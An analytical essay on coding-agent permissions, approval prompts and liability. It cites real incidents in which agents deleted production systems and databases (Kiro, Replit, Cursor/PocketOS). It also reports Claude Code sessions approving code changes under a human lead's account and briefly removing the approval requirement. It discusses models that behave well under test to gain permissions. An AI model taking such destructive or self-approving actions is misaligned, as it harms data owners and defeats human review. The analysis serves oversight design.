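Developers can easily abandon limits they set themselves, because they can remove a rule when a task becomes tedious. Employers can enforce limits more firmly, particularly if they also control the credentials and the network. For example, if the agent has no password for the live database, a developer can't give it access by changing the permission mode.

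Vendors have the most control over the harness, and they can change it while users and employers are relying on it. On 9 November, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles mods, add-on programs that Claude can write itself. A mod's tool calls no longer cause a prompt, even if the user has written an ask rule for that action. Deny rules and company policy still apply. A developer who relied on an ask rule would have to read a long changelog to discover that it no longer covered tool calls made by mods.

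### When central limits get in the way

The main objection to company policies is that they block legitimate work, because a security team can't foresee every useful command. Before adopting auto mode, the healthcare technology company Garner Health kept lists of approved commands by hand. Vorwerck reports that the company's platform engineering manager found this tedious and that the lists blocked commands that combined several steps.

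People who find a policy unworkable may get around it by using a personal account, switching to an unapproved agent or copying company code to a machine without managed settings. This could leave the company worse off, because it loses both the limits and the logs. At the self-driving company Nuro, engineers hated the prompts, but the company considered skipping permissions too dangerous. One engineer began building a substitute that sent each action to a small model, let routine ones through and passed sensitive ones to a person. That was a responsible response, but an employer can't count on every frustrated developer to do the same.

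The objection is strongest against long lists of approved commands, and much weaker against a few limits on what the agent can reach. Nuro's engineers still ban the most dangerous commands in their own settings. The payroll company Gusto routes its agents' connections to other tools through a controlled gateway. These examples show that a company can keep firm limits without approving each command, but not how often such arrangements succeed, because Anthropic selected these customers to promote auto mode.

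The best division is for each party to set the limits it understands and can enforce:

- The employer should control credentials, network access and the use of bypass mode, and should offer a quick way to request an exception.
- The developer should decide what the agent may do for a particular task within those limits, and should always be able to make them stricter.
- The vendor should provide a safe default and block a few actions that almost nobody wants.
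- A repository's settings should only be able to restrict its readers further.

Many developers have no employer to set the outer limits, so the vendor's default is often their only policy. Anthropic gave them a week's notice before changing its default. A developer working alone can get some of the protection an employer's limits would provide by running the agent under a separate account with no live credentials, so that a later change to the default can't give the agent access to any.

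## Do approval prompts shift liability to the user?

Critics argue that permission prompts shift blame to the user, who has formal authority to stop an action but too little information or attention to use it. Clicking "Yes" records the user's approval, so if the action does harm, the user is blamed despite having had the least real control over it.

An approval prompt changes little about who pays for damage under the vendors' contracts. However, it could count against the user when a court decides who was at fault, and it makes it easier for a company to blame the user for an accident.

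### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system. Elish says this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much was left. The operators relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the coverage neglected the designers of the control room, the managers who had ignored a recurring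 fault and the regulators who had overlooked valve maintenance. So a person can be in a moral crumple zone and still have made a mistake.

Elish's definition requires that the operator had limited control, that other people assign them more responsibility than that control justifies, and that the technology's reputation benefits.

Approvals meet the first condition only sometimes. A developer who approves `make clean` without knowing that it deletes the source code is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island, because the display leaves out the crucial fact. But a developer who understands a request to overwrite a colleague's branch and approves it has all the control they need. Many developers also chose the agent, its permission mode and the credentials it can use, whereas the operators had not designed their control room.

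A person can also be legally responsible for a machine that does most of the work. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that American pilots are responsible for the whole flight, although software controls the aircraft for most of it. Whether approvals meet the other two conditions depends on how contracts, courts and companies treat the user's "Yes".

### What the contracts say about approved actions

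Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything the service does on the user's behalf, such as changing software or processing data. The clause makes no exception for actions the user never saw. A user has the same contractual responsibility for a deletion whether they read and approved it, their automated reviewer allowed it, or they were working in bypass mode.

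Anthropic also tells users not to rely on any action without independent confirmation, and provides the service "as is". It limits its total liability to $100 or the user's last six months of fees, whichever is greater, so a person who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. Users must cover Anthropic's costs if someone else brings a claim over their use of the service. The disclaimers and the limit apply only as far as the law allows.

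Anthropic's documentation page *How we approach security* tells users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." The same page lists Anthropic's measures against "prompt fatigue", so the company makes users responsible for review while acknowledging that repeated prompts tire them. Since auto mode became the default, many users no longer do that review, but they remain responsible for the result.

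Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses on the Team and Enterprise plans and those using the API, leave the customer to decide where the agent's output needs human review. Neither side is liable for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data, and liability for other losses is limited to the fees from the previous 12 months. If an agent deletes a company's production database, most of the resulting losses are likely to be excluded. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that its service infringes someone's intellectual property, but makes no similar promise for damage an agent does.

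The limit is lower for previews. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability for them to $1,000 or the last 12 months of fees, whichever is less. This limit probably applied to businesses that tried auto mode while it was a research preview.

OpenAI's *Business Terms* likewise make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including what their end users do. Loyal Agents, a project that wants vendors to accept duties of loyalty and care towards users, compared the consumer terms of four AI products, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It classified all four as "implicit risk allocation" and found that paying for a subscription made no material difference.

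The vendors' terms already assign contractual liability to the customer, so a prompt doesn't shift it. In a business, the customer is the employer, and the developer who clicks "Yes" usually has no contract with the vendor.

### Fault and contributory fault

Contracts bind only those who agree to them. If an agent leaks a company's customer records, the customers may be able to sue the company or the vendor for negligence (roughly, causing harm by failing to take reasonable care). An approval could be evidence of that failure, but a court would still ask what a reasonable developer would have done when shown the same prompt.

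American judges sometimes apply a test named after the judge Learned Hand, which compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

B < P·L

If reading a prompt carefully takes 13 seconds longer than glancing at it, as in earlier estimates, and a developer's time costs $100 an hour, careful reading adds about 36 cents per prompt. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, as those estimates also assume, and careful reading catches half of the dangerous ones, it is worth the time only when a dangerous request would cause a loss of more than about $720. On these figures, a developer could reasonably skim a request to run tests on a copy of the project, but not one to change a live database.

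The test works only if the developer can tell the two kinds of request apart before reading them closely. A dialog that makes them look alike therefore weakens the case for holding the developer liable and strengthens the case against the dialog's designer.

If the person claiming compensation was also careless (contributory fault), most legal systems reduce the compensation in proportion to that person's share of the fault, while a few American states refuse it altogether. Suppose a company loses $100,000 and a court assigns 70% of the fault to the vendor, for a misleading dialog, and 30% to the company, because its developer approved the command. The company would be entitled to $70,000. But if the contract limits the vendor's liability to the $20,000 the company paid in fees that year, the company gets at most $20,000, whether or not its developer approved the command.

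Employers generally have to compensate outsiders for harm their employees negligently cause at work, so a staff developer who approves prompts by reflex will seldom pay the damages. The developer is more likely to be disciplined or fired.

A person who monitors an automated system can face criminal charges when it causes harm. Elish's article opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Few coding accidents will lead to criminal charges, but the case shows that a court can hold an inattentive monitor responsible even though the job makes it hard to stay attentive.

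### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an injured person can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They have to show that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. Coding agents receive updates every few days, so courts may have to decide which updates are large enough to create a new product.

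Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking reasonably foreseeable use into account. Reflexive approval is foreseeable, since Anthropic itself published the finding that testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The directive's preamble also states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, which weakens the defence that the dialog displayed the command. But a vendor could argue that it responded to the evidence by making a safer mode the default.

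Vendors can't use contract terms to exclude or limit this liability, so Anthropic's $100 limit would not apply to a valid claim. A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, so a user's "Yes" could count heavily against their own claim. But if a developer's approval helped a defective product injure someone else, the approval would not reduce what the manufacturer owes that person.

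The directive covers few of the losses that coding agents typically cause. Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used professionally, even if the owner also uses the data privately.

| Loss | Would the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes someone's private photos | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused it |
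| An agent deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the freelancer uses the data professionally |
| An agent deletes a company's live database | No, because the claimant is a company and the data are professional |
| An agent sends an access key to an outsider | Not for the leak alone, because it doesn't destroy or corrupt data |
| A device injures its owner because of a fault that an agent wrote into its software | Yes, with the device's manufacturer as the obvious defendant |

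Even the owner of the photos could claim little if they could restore the photos from a backup for free. In the last case, the device's manufacturer couldn't escape liability by showing that an agent wrote the faulty code or that a developer approved it.

Companies that lose data must therefore rely on their contracts and on ordinary national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Article 14 of the EU AI Act won't usually help either, because it rarely covers coding agents.

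### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, a coding agent made by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had contributed to a 13-hour outage at AWS two months earlier. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

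According to this account, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same access rights, and the changes didn't need the usual approval from a second person. A senior employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, prompted no customer inquiries, and could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

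The two accounts are largely compatible, since an agent can choose a destructive step and overly broad permissions can let it succeed. Amazon is right that narrower access would have prevented the damage whatever the agent decided, as it would have when Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's database. But the broad permissions don't explain why Kiro chose the deletion.

Amazon also told The Decoder that Kiro "puts developers in control" and by default requests authorisation before any action. No published account establishes whether Kiro showed a prompt before the deletion, or whether anyone approved it. Amazon could cite the prompt in its defence either way, because when users can turn off a safeguard, the vendor can blame the accident on whoever turned it off.

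The phrase "user error" protected Kiro's reputation, so Elish's third condition fits well. The second condition is harder to judge. Amazon didn't name the engineer or report any punishment, and someone else may have misconfigured the access controls. Amazon was also the vendor, the employer and the customer at once, so it couldn't leave an outside customer with the loss. It responded by training staff and requiring a colleague's review before anyone could have production access. The review requirement changed the system, which would make little sense if one careless user had been the whole problem.

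Amazon used similar language about later incidents. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that only one of them had involved AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's "user error" have a broader impact than it should have. Fortune also cites a CNBC report that an internal document Amazon had prepared for a meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before the meeting. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or made the problem look smaller.

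### Approvals that agents gave in a person's name

An approval can also make someone answerable for a decision they may not have made. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a startup that builds software for credit funds, where Manji is the technical lead. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a business protects its customers' data, and planned to use GitHub approvals as evidence that a second person had accepted each change.

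From 3 October 2026, GitHub accepted a change into the main version of the product only if it had passed its tests and an account other than the author's had approved it. All 263 changes merged over the next two weeks, excluding routine bot updates, met both requirements. But for 71 of them (27%), a Claude Code session had submitted the only approval through the account of Manji, the technical lead. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also showed signs that an agent had worked on it.

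The 71 changes may have been reviewed despite these figures. Manji made some of the decisions and had a session pass them on, and left others to sessions assigned to review critically, but kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell who decided on a given change. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product, and Manji expects an auditor to read them as the lead's own approvals. If one of them caused a data leak, the record would point to Manji.

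Approvals that came from people were also less informative than they looked. One engineer had agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checked their findings before posting. The engineer approved two changes on the condition that a related fix would follow. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

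The agents could suspend the rule because they used Manji's account, which had the right to change it. On 29 September, before the stricter period began, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the requirement ten seconds later.

Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use, and stating what a person's approval should mean. The company had not yet made these changes at the time of writing. The study covers one company with three engineers, its author directed the agents, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. Still, an agent can approve changes under a person's name on any platform where it works through that person's account.

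It is normally harder for an agent to answer its own permission prompts, because the harness waits for the user. But a recorded "Yes" still shows only that someone accepted the action, not whether they read the command, understood it or could have known what it would do.

### Reasons to hold users responsible

Users know things about their own systems that no vendor can. If vendors had to pay for every mistake that depends on such knowledge, they would probably block much legitimate work to protect themselves, and users would have less reason to look after their own backups and credentials.

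Consent also matters in its own right. A person who asks for a risky deployment, understands the risk and approves it has made a choice about their own project, so it would be odd to blame the vendor for the outcome. This argument depends on the person understanding what they approved, so it is much weaker when they click "Yes" by reflex.

A record of prompts and answers can also protect the user by showing that an agent acted without asking, or that the description in the dialog didn't match the command. After Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's database, Jason Lemkin's written warnings made it hard to present the deletion as something he had wanted. To protect the user, the record has to include what the dialog displayed as well as the answer.

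It seems fairest to hold responsible whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. If a developer approves a push to the wrong branch when the dialog clearly named that branch, that is usually the developer. If credentials allow access to the live database without good reason, it is the employer, and if the dialog conceals a deletion, it is the vendor. Several of them may share responsibility for one accident, even though the approval click identifies only the developer.

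### Effect, intention and the courts

None of this shows that vendors designed prompts to shift blame. Prompts also stop harmful actions, though less often than people assume, and operating systems used similar dialogs long before coding agents existed. Anthropic's decision to replace most prompts with an automated reviewer is only weak evidence against such a motive, because the company gave up no contractual protection. Its terms make users responsible for all actions with or without prompts.

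Vendors chose their liability clauses deliberately, and Anthropic deliberately required users to accept responsibility before entering bypass mode. But software companies routinely limit their liability, and the wish to avoid losses that could bankrupt them is enough to explain it. Only internal documents or testimony could prove that vendors intended approval prompts to shift liability to users. Users can end up in a moral crumple zone even if vendors didn't intend it, since Elish's definition includes accidental ones.

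No court appears to have ruled on who bears the loss when a user approves a coding agent's harmful action. A tribunal in British Columbia came somewhat close in 2024, when it held Air Canada liable for wrong advice from its website chatbot and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the customer had only relied on the advice and hadn't approved anything the chatbot did.

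Disputes over coding agents may already be starting. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running an Anthropic model, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and its founder contacted lawyers. A court might have to divide responsibility among PocketOS, the maker of the agent, the maker of the model and the cloud provider, because each controlled a different part of the incident.

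Many such disputes will never produce a public ruling, because Anthropic's commercial terms send them to binding arbitration (in Dublin for customers in Europe and in San Francisco for everyone else), and arbitrators' decisions usually stay private. The first judgments may therefore come in cases brought by people who never accepted a vendor's terms, such as a business's customer whose data disappeared after somebody else clicked "Yes".

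## Could permissions be widened on evidence of reliability?

Coding agents often gain permission to run a command without asking when a tired developer clicks "don't ask again", although nobody has checked how safely the agent uses that command. Wang and colleagues point out that such clicks keep widening what an agent may do. As of April 2026, none of the 21 products they examined had a principled way to both widen and narrow permissions.

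An alternative is to define permission tiers, each covering specified actions in a specified environment, and to set a reliability requirement for each tier. For instance, an agent could run tests without prompts only after doing so thousands of times without causing damage, and it would lose that permission if conditions changed. This looks practical for frequent actions that are easy to undo. For deployments and other rare, high-stakes actions, collecting enough evidence could take decades, so it makes more sense to limit the damage they can do.

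### Five levels and a certificate

Scales of automation are not new. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels named after the user's role:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
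2. Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, but asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs credentials or wants to do something consequential.
5. Observer: the agent works alone, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off.

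Codex's default setting is close to Level 4. Bypass mode is close to Level 5, although its users can still interrupt and redirect the agent.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy, which is how far an agent is designed to work without its user, from agency, which depends on what its tools let it do. A permission prompt reduces autonomy and a sandbox reduces agency, so a permission tier has to specify both. They also note that a Level 4 agent is about as risky as a Level 5 agent if the only difference between them is a simple approval.

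One proposed use of the levels is an autonomy certificate, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The agent's developer would submit a working copy and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent stays at or below that level. A third party would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, perhaps through a faster procedure for minor updates.

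Such a certificate would describe how much an agent involves its user, not how often it causes damage. An agent that always asked before deleting a database could qualify for Level 4 even if most of the actions it proposed were bad ideas.

Feng and colleagues also sketch an "assisted evaluation" that comes closer to measuring reliability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help from a user, until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. An agent that reaches the threshold alone counts as Level 5. This fits awkwardly with their view that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, because a more capable agent would get a higher level. A success rate of, say, 95% is also little help in estimating the rate of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 actions.

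### What developers want before granting more

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 answers into four overlapping categories. The most common was greater reliability (66%). The other three were observability, meaning that people can tell what agents do and why (35%); limits set by permissions and safeguards (34%); and reversibility, meaning that people can limit or undo mistakes (19%). At least one of these three appeared in 59% of the answers. One developer would grant broad freedom if it were "difficult for the agent to create a large, silent failure."

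Developers mentioned limits mainly when asked about autonomy. Among the 90 who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits as a condition for more autonomy, but only 12% did so when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. The gap may be partly because the second question allowed only one improvement.

Developers' preferences about interruptions also suggest dividing permission tiers by the consequences of an action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. Wu and colleagues had planned to use Feng and colleagues' five levels in the survey, but pilot participants found them difficult and slow to interpret. Tiers named after actions, such as "run tests" or "deploy", would probably be easier to use as settings.

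All four conditions matter for an entry test. Failures are easier to count when an agent is observable, and each failure does less harm if the agent is also bounded and its actions are reversible, so a shorter track record is enough.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose that each action has the same small chance p of doing damage, and that one action's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance of n clean actions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

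(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that an agent does damage less than once in 10,000 actions, a team would need to observe about 30,000 actions in a row without damage, according to the statistical rule of three. An agent taking 500 actions a day would need 60 days to reach that number. Even then, the agent could still be doing damage about once every 20 days. If one failure occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 47,000 actions, so a team should decide beforehand how many failures it will accept.

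This calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a share d of them, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(d·n)

If d is 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, the same assurance takes about 220,000 actions, or 440 days. The testers judged commands that had not yet run, and some damage is easier to notice afterwards. The owner of a deleted database soon finds out, for example, though a leaked key may never be noticed.

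Past approvals are therefore weak evidence of safety. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands has a 48% chance of approving five dangerous commands in a row, and a 5.4% chance of approving 20. Because 5.4% is above 5%, 20 straight approvals from this reviewer don't rule out, by the 95% standard, that all 20 commands were dangerous. That possibility is implausible for an ordinary coding agent because most commands are already known to be harmless, and the approvals add almost no further evidence.

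Real actions also aren't independent. A thousand runs of one test command provide much less information than a thousand different commands. If actions come in sessions of 50, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of clean actions grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, from 30,000 to 177,000.

### Learning permissions from approvals

Some researchers nevertheless use people's past decisions to set permissions. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to check in with its developer. A small statistical model uses 13 features to score each proposed action, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, earlier approvals and denials, and the agent's stated confidence. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but were flagged for later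 inspection, and those below 0.20 led to a check-in. Each decision by the developer updates the model, so five approvals on one file make later check-ins there less likely, and three denials make them more likely.

Hedwig can tighten permissions as well as loosen them. Failed tests count as a warning sign, and a developer can withdraw trust for one topic without erasing everything else Hedwig has learned. Hedwig enforces fixed limits separately, such as a ban on editing production settings.

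Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with invented decision histories, one from a cautious developer and one from a permissive one. Hedwig carried out two small programming tasks involving 11 file changes. With the cautious history, a language model judged that the developer would want to review four of the changes. Hedwig checked in on all four, and on two others. Claude Code, with written instructions to ask about such changes, asked about two of the four, not counting its ordinary permission prompts. With the permissive history, Hedwig checked in four times, though the language model judged none of these check-ins necessary. Each condition ran only once, and no real users took part.

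The test measured whether Hedwig followed a developer's preferences, not whether it prevented harm. If Hedwig perfectly imitated Anthropic's average tester, it would let through 86% of dangerous commands. Hedwig also infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins once they have approved at least 90% of actions, and Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. In a separate demonstration with three invented developers, training increased the weight given to the agent's confidence for all three, so a confidently wrong agent would face fewer check-ins. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible.

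Salerno and colleagues mention another system, which predicts data-access decisions from context and earlier choices. It too could reproduce the user's mistakes. Learning from approvals makes more sense for matters of taste, such as whether a developer wants to discuss the design of a new function, because there the developer's preference is the right answer.

### Planted requests for reviewers

Approvals would be better evidence of an agent's reliability if an employer knew how often its reviewers catch dangerous requests. Airports measure how often baggage screeners catch threats with Threat Image Projection, which plants pictures of weapons in X-ray images of bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted threats.

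With a coding agent, a planted test could work like this:

1. When the agent is about to raise an ordinary prompt, the harness occasionally holds that request back.
2. It shows a dangerous request instead, using the project's real file and branch names.
3. Whatever the developer answers, the harness discards the planted command, explains the test and then shows the real request.
4. It records the result alongside the developer's answers to harmless prompts.

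Suppose a team's reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted requests. The 95% interval for their catch rate is roughly 71% to 87%. Using the lower end to be safe, the team would need about 42,000 approved actions without a detected failure to support a bound of 1 in 10,000, compared with 220,000 at the testers' catch rate. This calculation holds only if the planted requests are about as hard to recognise as the agent's real mistakes.

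Airports have had trouble making planted images realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. After the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the images, 34% either contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

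A planted request to wipe the whole computer in the middle of a change to button colours would be too obviously out of place to be a good test. Better tests would come from the team's own near misses, such as a push to the wrong branch or a clean-up job that includes a colleague's files. If nearly everyone misses the same planted request, the employer should check whether the dialog is at fault before blaming the reviewers.

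The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests easier measures, such as how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but a low rate is weak evidence when dangerous requests are rare. Response times may be more useful, since nobody can read a long command in half a second, but a slow response doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the command.

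### An example with five tiers

A hypothetical web shop has 20 developers who use coding agents. On a working day, the agents read files 6,000 times, make 2,500 edits, run tests 1,400 times, use the network 90 times and deploy 10 times.

The entry tests should be stricter where a failure would cost more. On earlier assumptions, careful reading of a prompt costs 36 cents of a developer's time and catches half of the dangerous requests. If a failure costs L dollars, the prompt stops being worth the developer's time when:

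p × 0.5 × L < 0.36

Replacing p with 3/n gives n > 4.2 × L, so the team needs about four clean actions for every dollar a failure could cost. The table uses assumed losses of $20 for a bad edit and $1,000 for a failure in each of the next three tiers.

| Tier | Evidence required | Environment covered | What revokes it | Why a new model reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Staff try to open blocked files with each of the agent's tools, and fail | Project folder without secrets | Someone adds a secret to the folder | It may search more widely |
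| Edit the project | About 80 clean edits, each reviewed | Private branch with automatic backups | A backup fails, or unrequested edits recur | It may rewrite more than the task needs |
| Run tests | 4,200 clean runs, with their effects recorded | Sandbox with no network or live credentials | The test script or a dependency changes | It may alter the tests themselves |
| Use the network | 4,200 clean requests, checked against traffic records | Approved addresses, with no customer data in the sandbox | An unexplained upload, or sensitive data enters the sandbox | It may combine permitted services in new ways |
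| Deploy | 4,200 clean deployments | Releases to a few customers first, with tested rollback | An incident or a failed rollback | It may choose riskier ways to make a change |

The prompts stay on while the team gathers the evidence. The team would have enough evidence on edits within an hour and on test runs in three working days. These times are minimums because they assume that actions are independent and that no failures are overlooked.

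The team could widen permissions for network use after about 47 working days, but only because the sandbox holds no customer data. If a leak could cost $100,000, the team would need about 420,000 clean requests, which would take nearly 19 years. Keeping customer data out of the sandbox shortens the wait far more than any improvement in reviewing could.

Gathering enough evidence to let the agent deploy without approval would take 420 working days even with small releases and tested rollback, and about 168 years if a bad deployment could cost $100,000. The team will almost certainly change models before then, so a person should keep approving deployments. With only ten a day, there is time to read each request properly.

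The team could replay recorded tasks with a new model in a copy of the project and compare its results with the old model's, so the new model wouldn't have to build a record from scratch. Until it passed, the old model could keep working under its existing permissions, or the team could bring back the prompts for that tier. The test would be needed even after a small change in version number, because the model's behaviour could still change a lot.

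### When the evidence stops applying

An agent can become less safe even if nobody changes its model. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system that keeps permissions tied to current evidence. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if:

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Here Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. In the web shop, a genuine log of 4,200 clean test runs stays valid, but it no longer applies once someone connects the tests to a live database.

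When evidence no longer counts, the system recalculates the agent's permissions, which can never exceed a maximum set by the person in charge, and gives the new set a new number. In Shajari's example, a trade authorised under number 41 is still queued when the agent's trading limit shrinks and the number becomes 42. The system rejects the old authorisation before the trade goes through. A coding agent would need the same check for a deployment that someone approved shortly before conditions changed.

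Shajari tested the system only with a simulated trading agent. The system also relies on people to record which evidence depends on which conditions. If nobody has recorded that the test results assume a disposable database, connecting a live one may not trigger a review.

### Failures that don't occur at random

The rule of three assumes that failures are random, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in real work, in which case its clean record would describe only its behaviour under test. A misaligned model that planned ahead would have a reason to behave well until it received the permissions it needed, so no number of clean edits could show what it would do with access to the live system.

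Feng and colleagues raise a related worry, that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve riskier actions. Counting failures in real work helps with the problem that agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. Harmless decoys, such as dummy passwords that no task requires, also help, but a capable model might recognise those too.

Prompt injection causes a similar problem because an attacker decides when the failure happens, so a year without an attack is no evidence that the agent would resist one. For both problems, the safest tiers are those in which even a hostile agent could do little damage.

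The formula also doesn't work for a loss that would bankrupt the company. It compares average costs, and a company that has closed can't make up the loss with the time it saved on prompts. Any action that could cause such a loss should still require a prompt, however reliable the agent has been, and where possible the agent shouldn't have the credentials to perform it.

### Who would pay for and certify the tests

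If each test action cost 10 cents, 4,200 actions would cost $420 and 420,000 would cost $42,000, for each tier and each new model. Designing realistic tasks and detecting the damage reliably would probably cost more. A vendor can spread these costs over many customers, but freelancers and other small users can't, so they will depend on tests that others have run.

Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies, nonprofits or companies could issue certificates. They name the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as possible issuers. A vendor certifying its own agent would have a conflict of interest, and a company paid by the vendor might have a milder one.

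An outside body could not examine every customer's project, however, but it could test an agent in a standard sandbox and publish the failure rate and the test conditions. Each employer would then have to confirm that its own environment matched those conditions and keep counting failures there.

### What vendors and governments do now

No vendor, standards body or government appears to make an agent's permissions depend on its measured failure rate. Singapore's framework has many of the parts needed to do this. According to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the country's digital ministry announced the framework in January, and IMDA updated it in May and June.

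The framework is voluntary. It recommends matching an agent's freedom to the severity and reversibility of its actions, testing before deployment whether the agent completes tasks and follows policies, and then introducing it gradually. It also advises organisations to decide which changes trigger a new review, but each organisation judges for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

One of IMDA's case studies describes tiers much like those in the web shop example. The software company Dayos scored its IT support requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments. Dayos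 plans to reconsider some of those once safeguards have been shown to work in real use, but the case study doesn't specify how low the failure rate would have to be.

The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of autonomy and requires more review at the higher ones. It is adding software that enforces its policies while agents run before it enables those higher levels. Under this approach, agents gain autonomy when the company adds a safeguard, regardless of their record of reliability.

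Some coding agents tighten permissions in response to a warning sign. Tencent's CodeBuddy can prompt the user again about a suspicious command even if the user has permanently approved that type of command. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Both react to recent events without estimating how reliable the agent is.

Other frameworks are less specific. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones. NIST, the US federal standards agency, was still asking in February 2026 how organisations might identify agents and which standards could govern their access, in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The law firm Pillsbury lists both agent permissions and testing methods among the topics of NIST's wider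 work on agent standards, so a future standard could connect the two.

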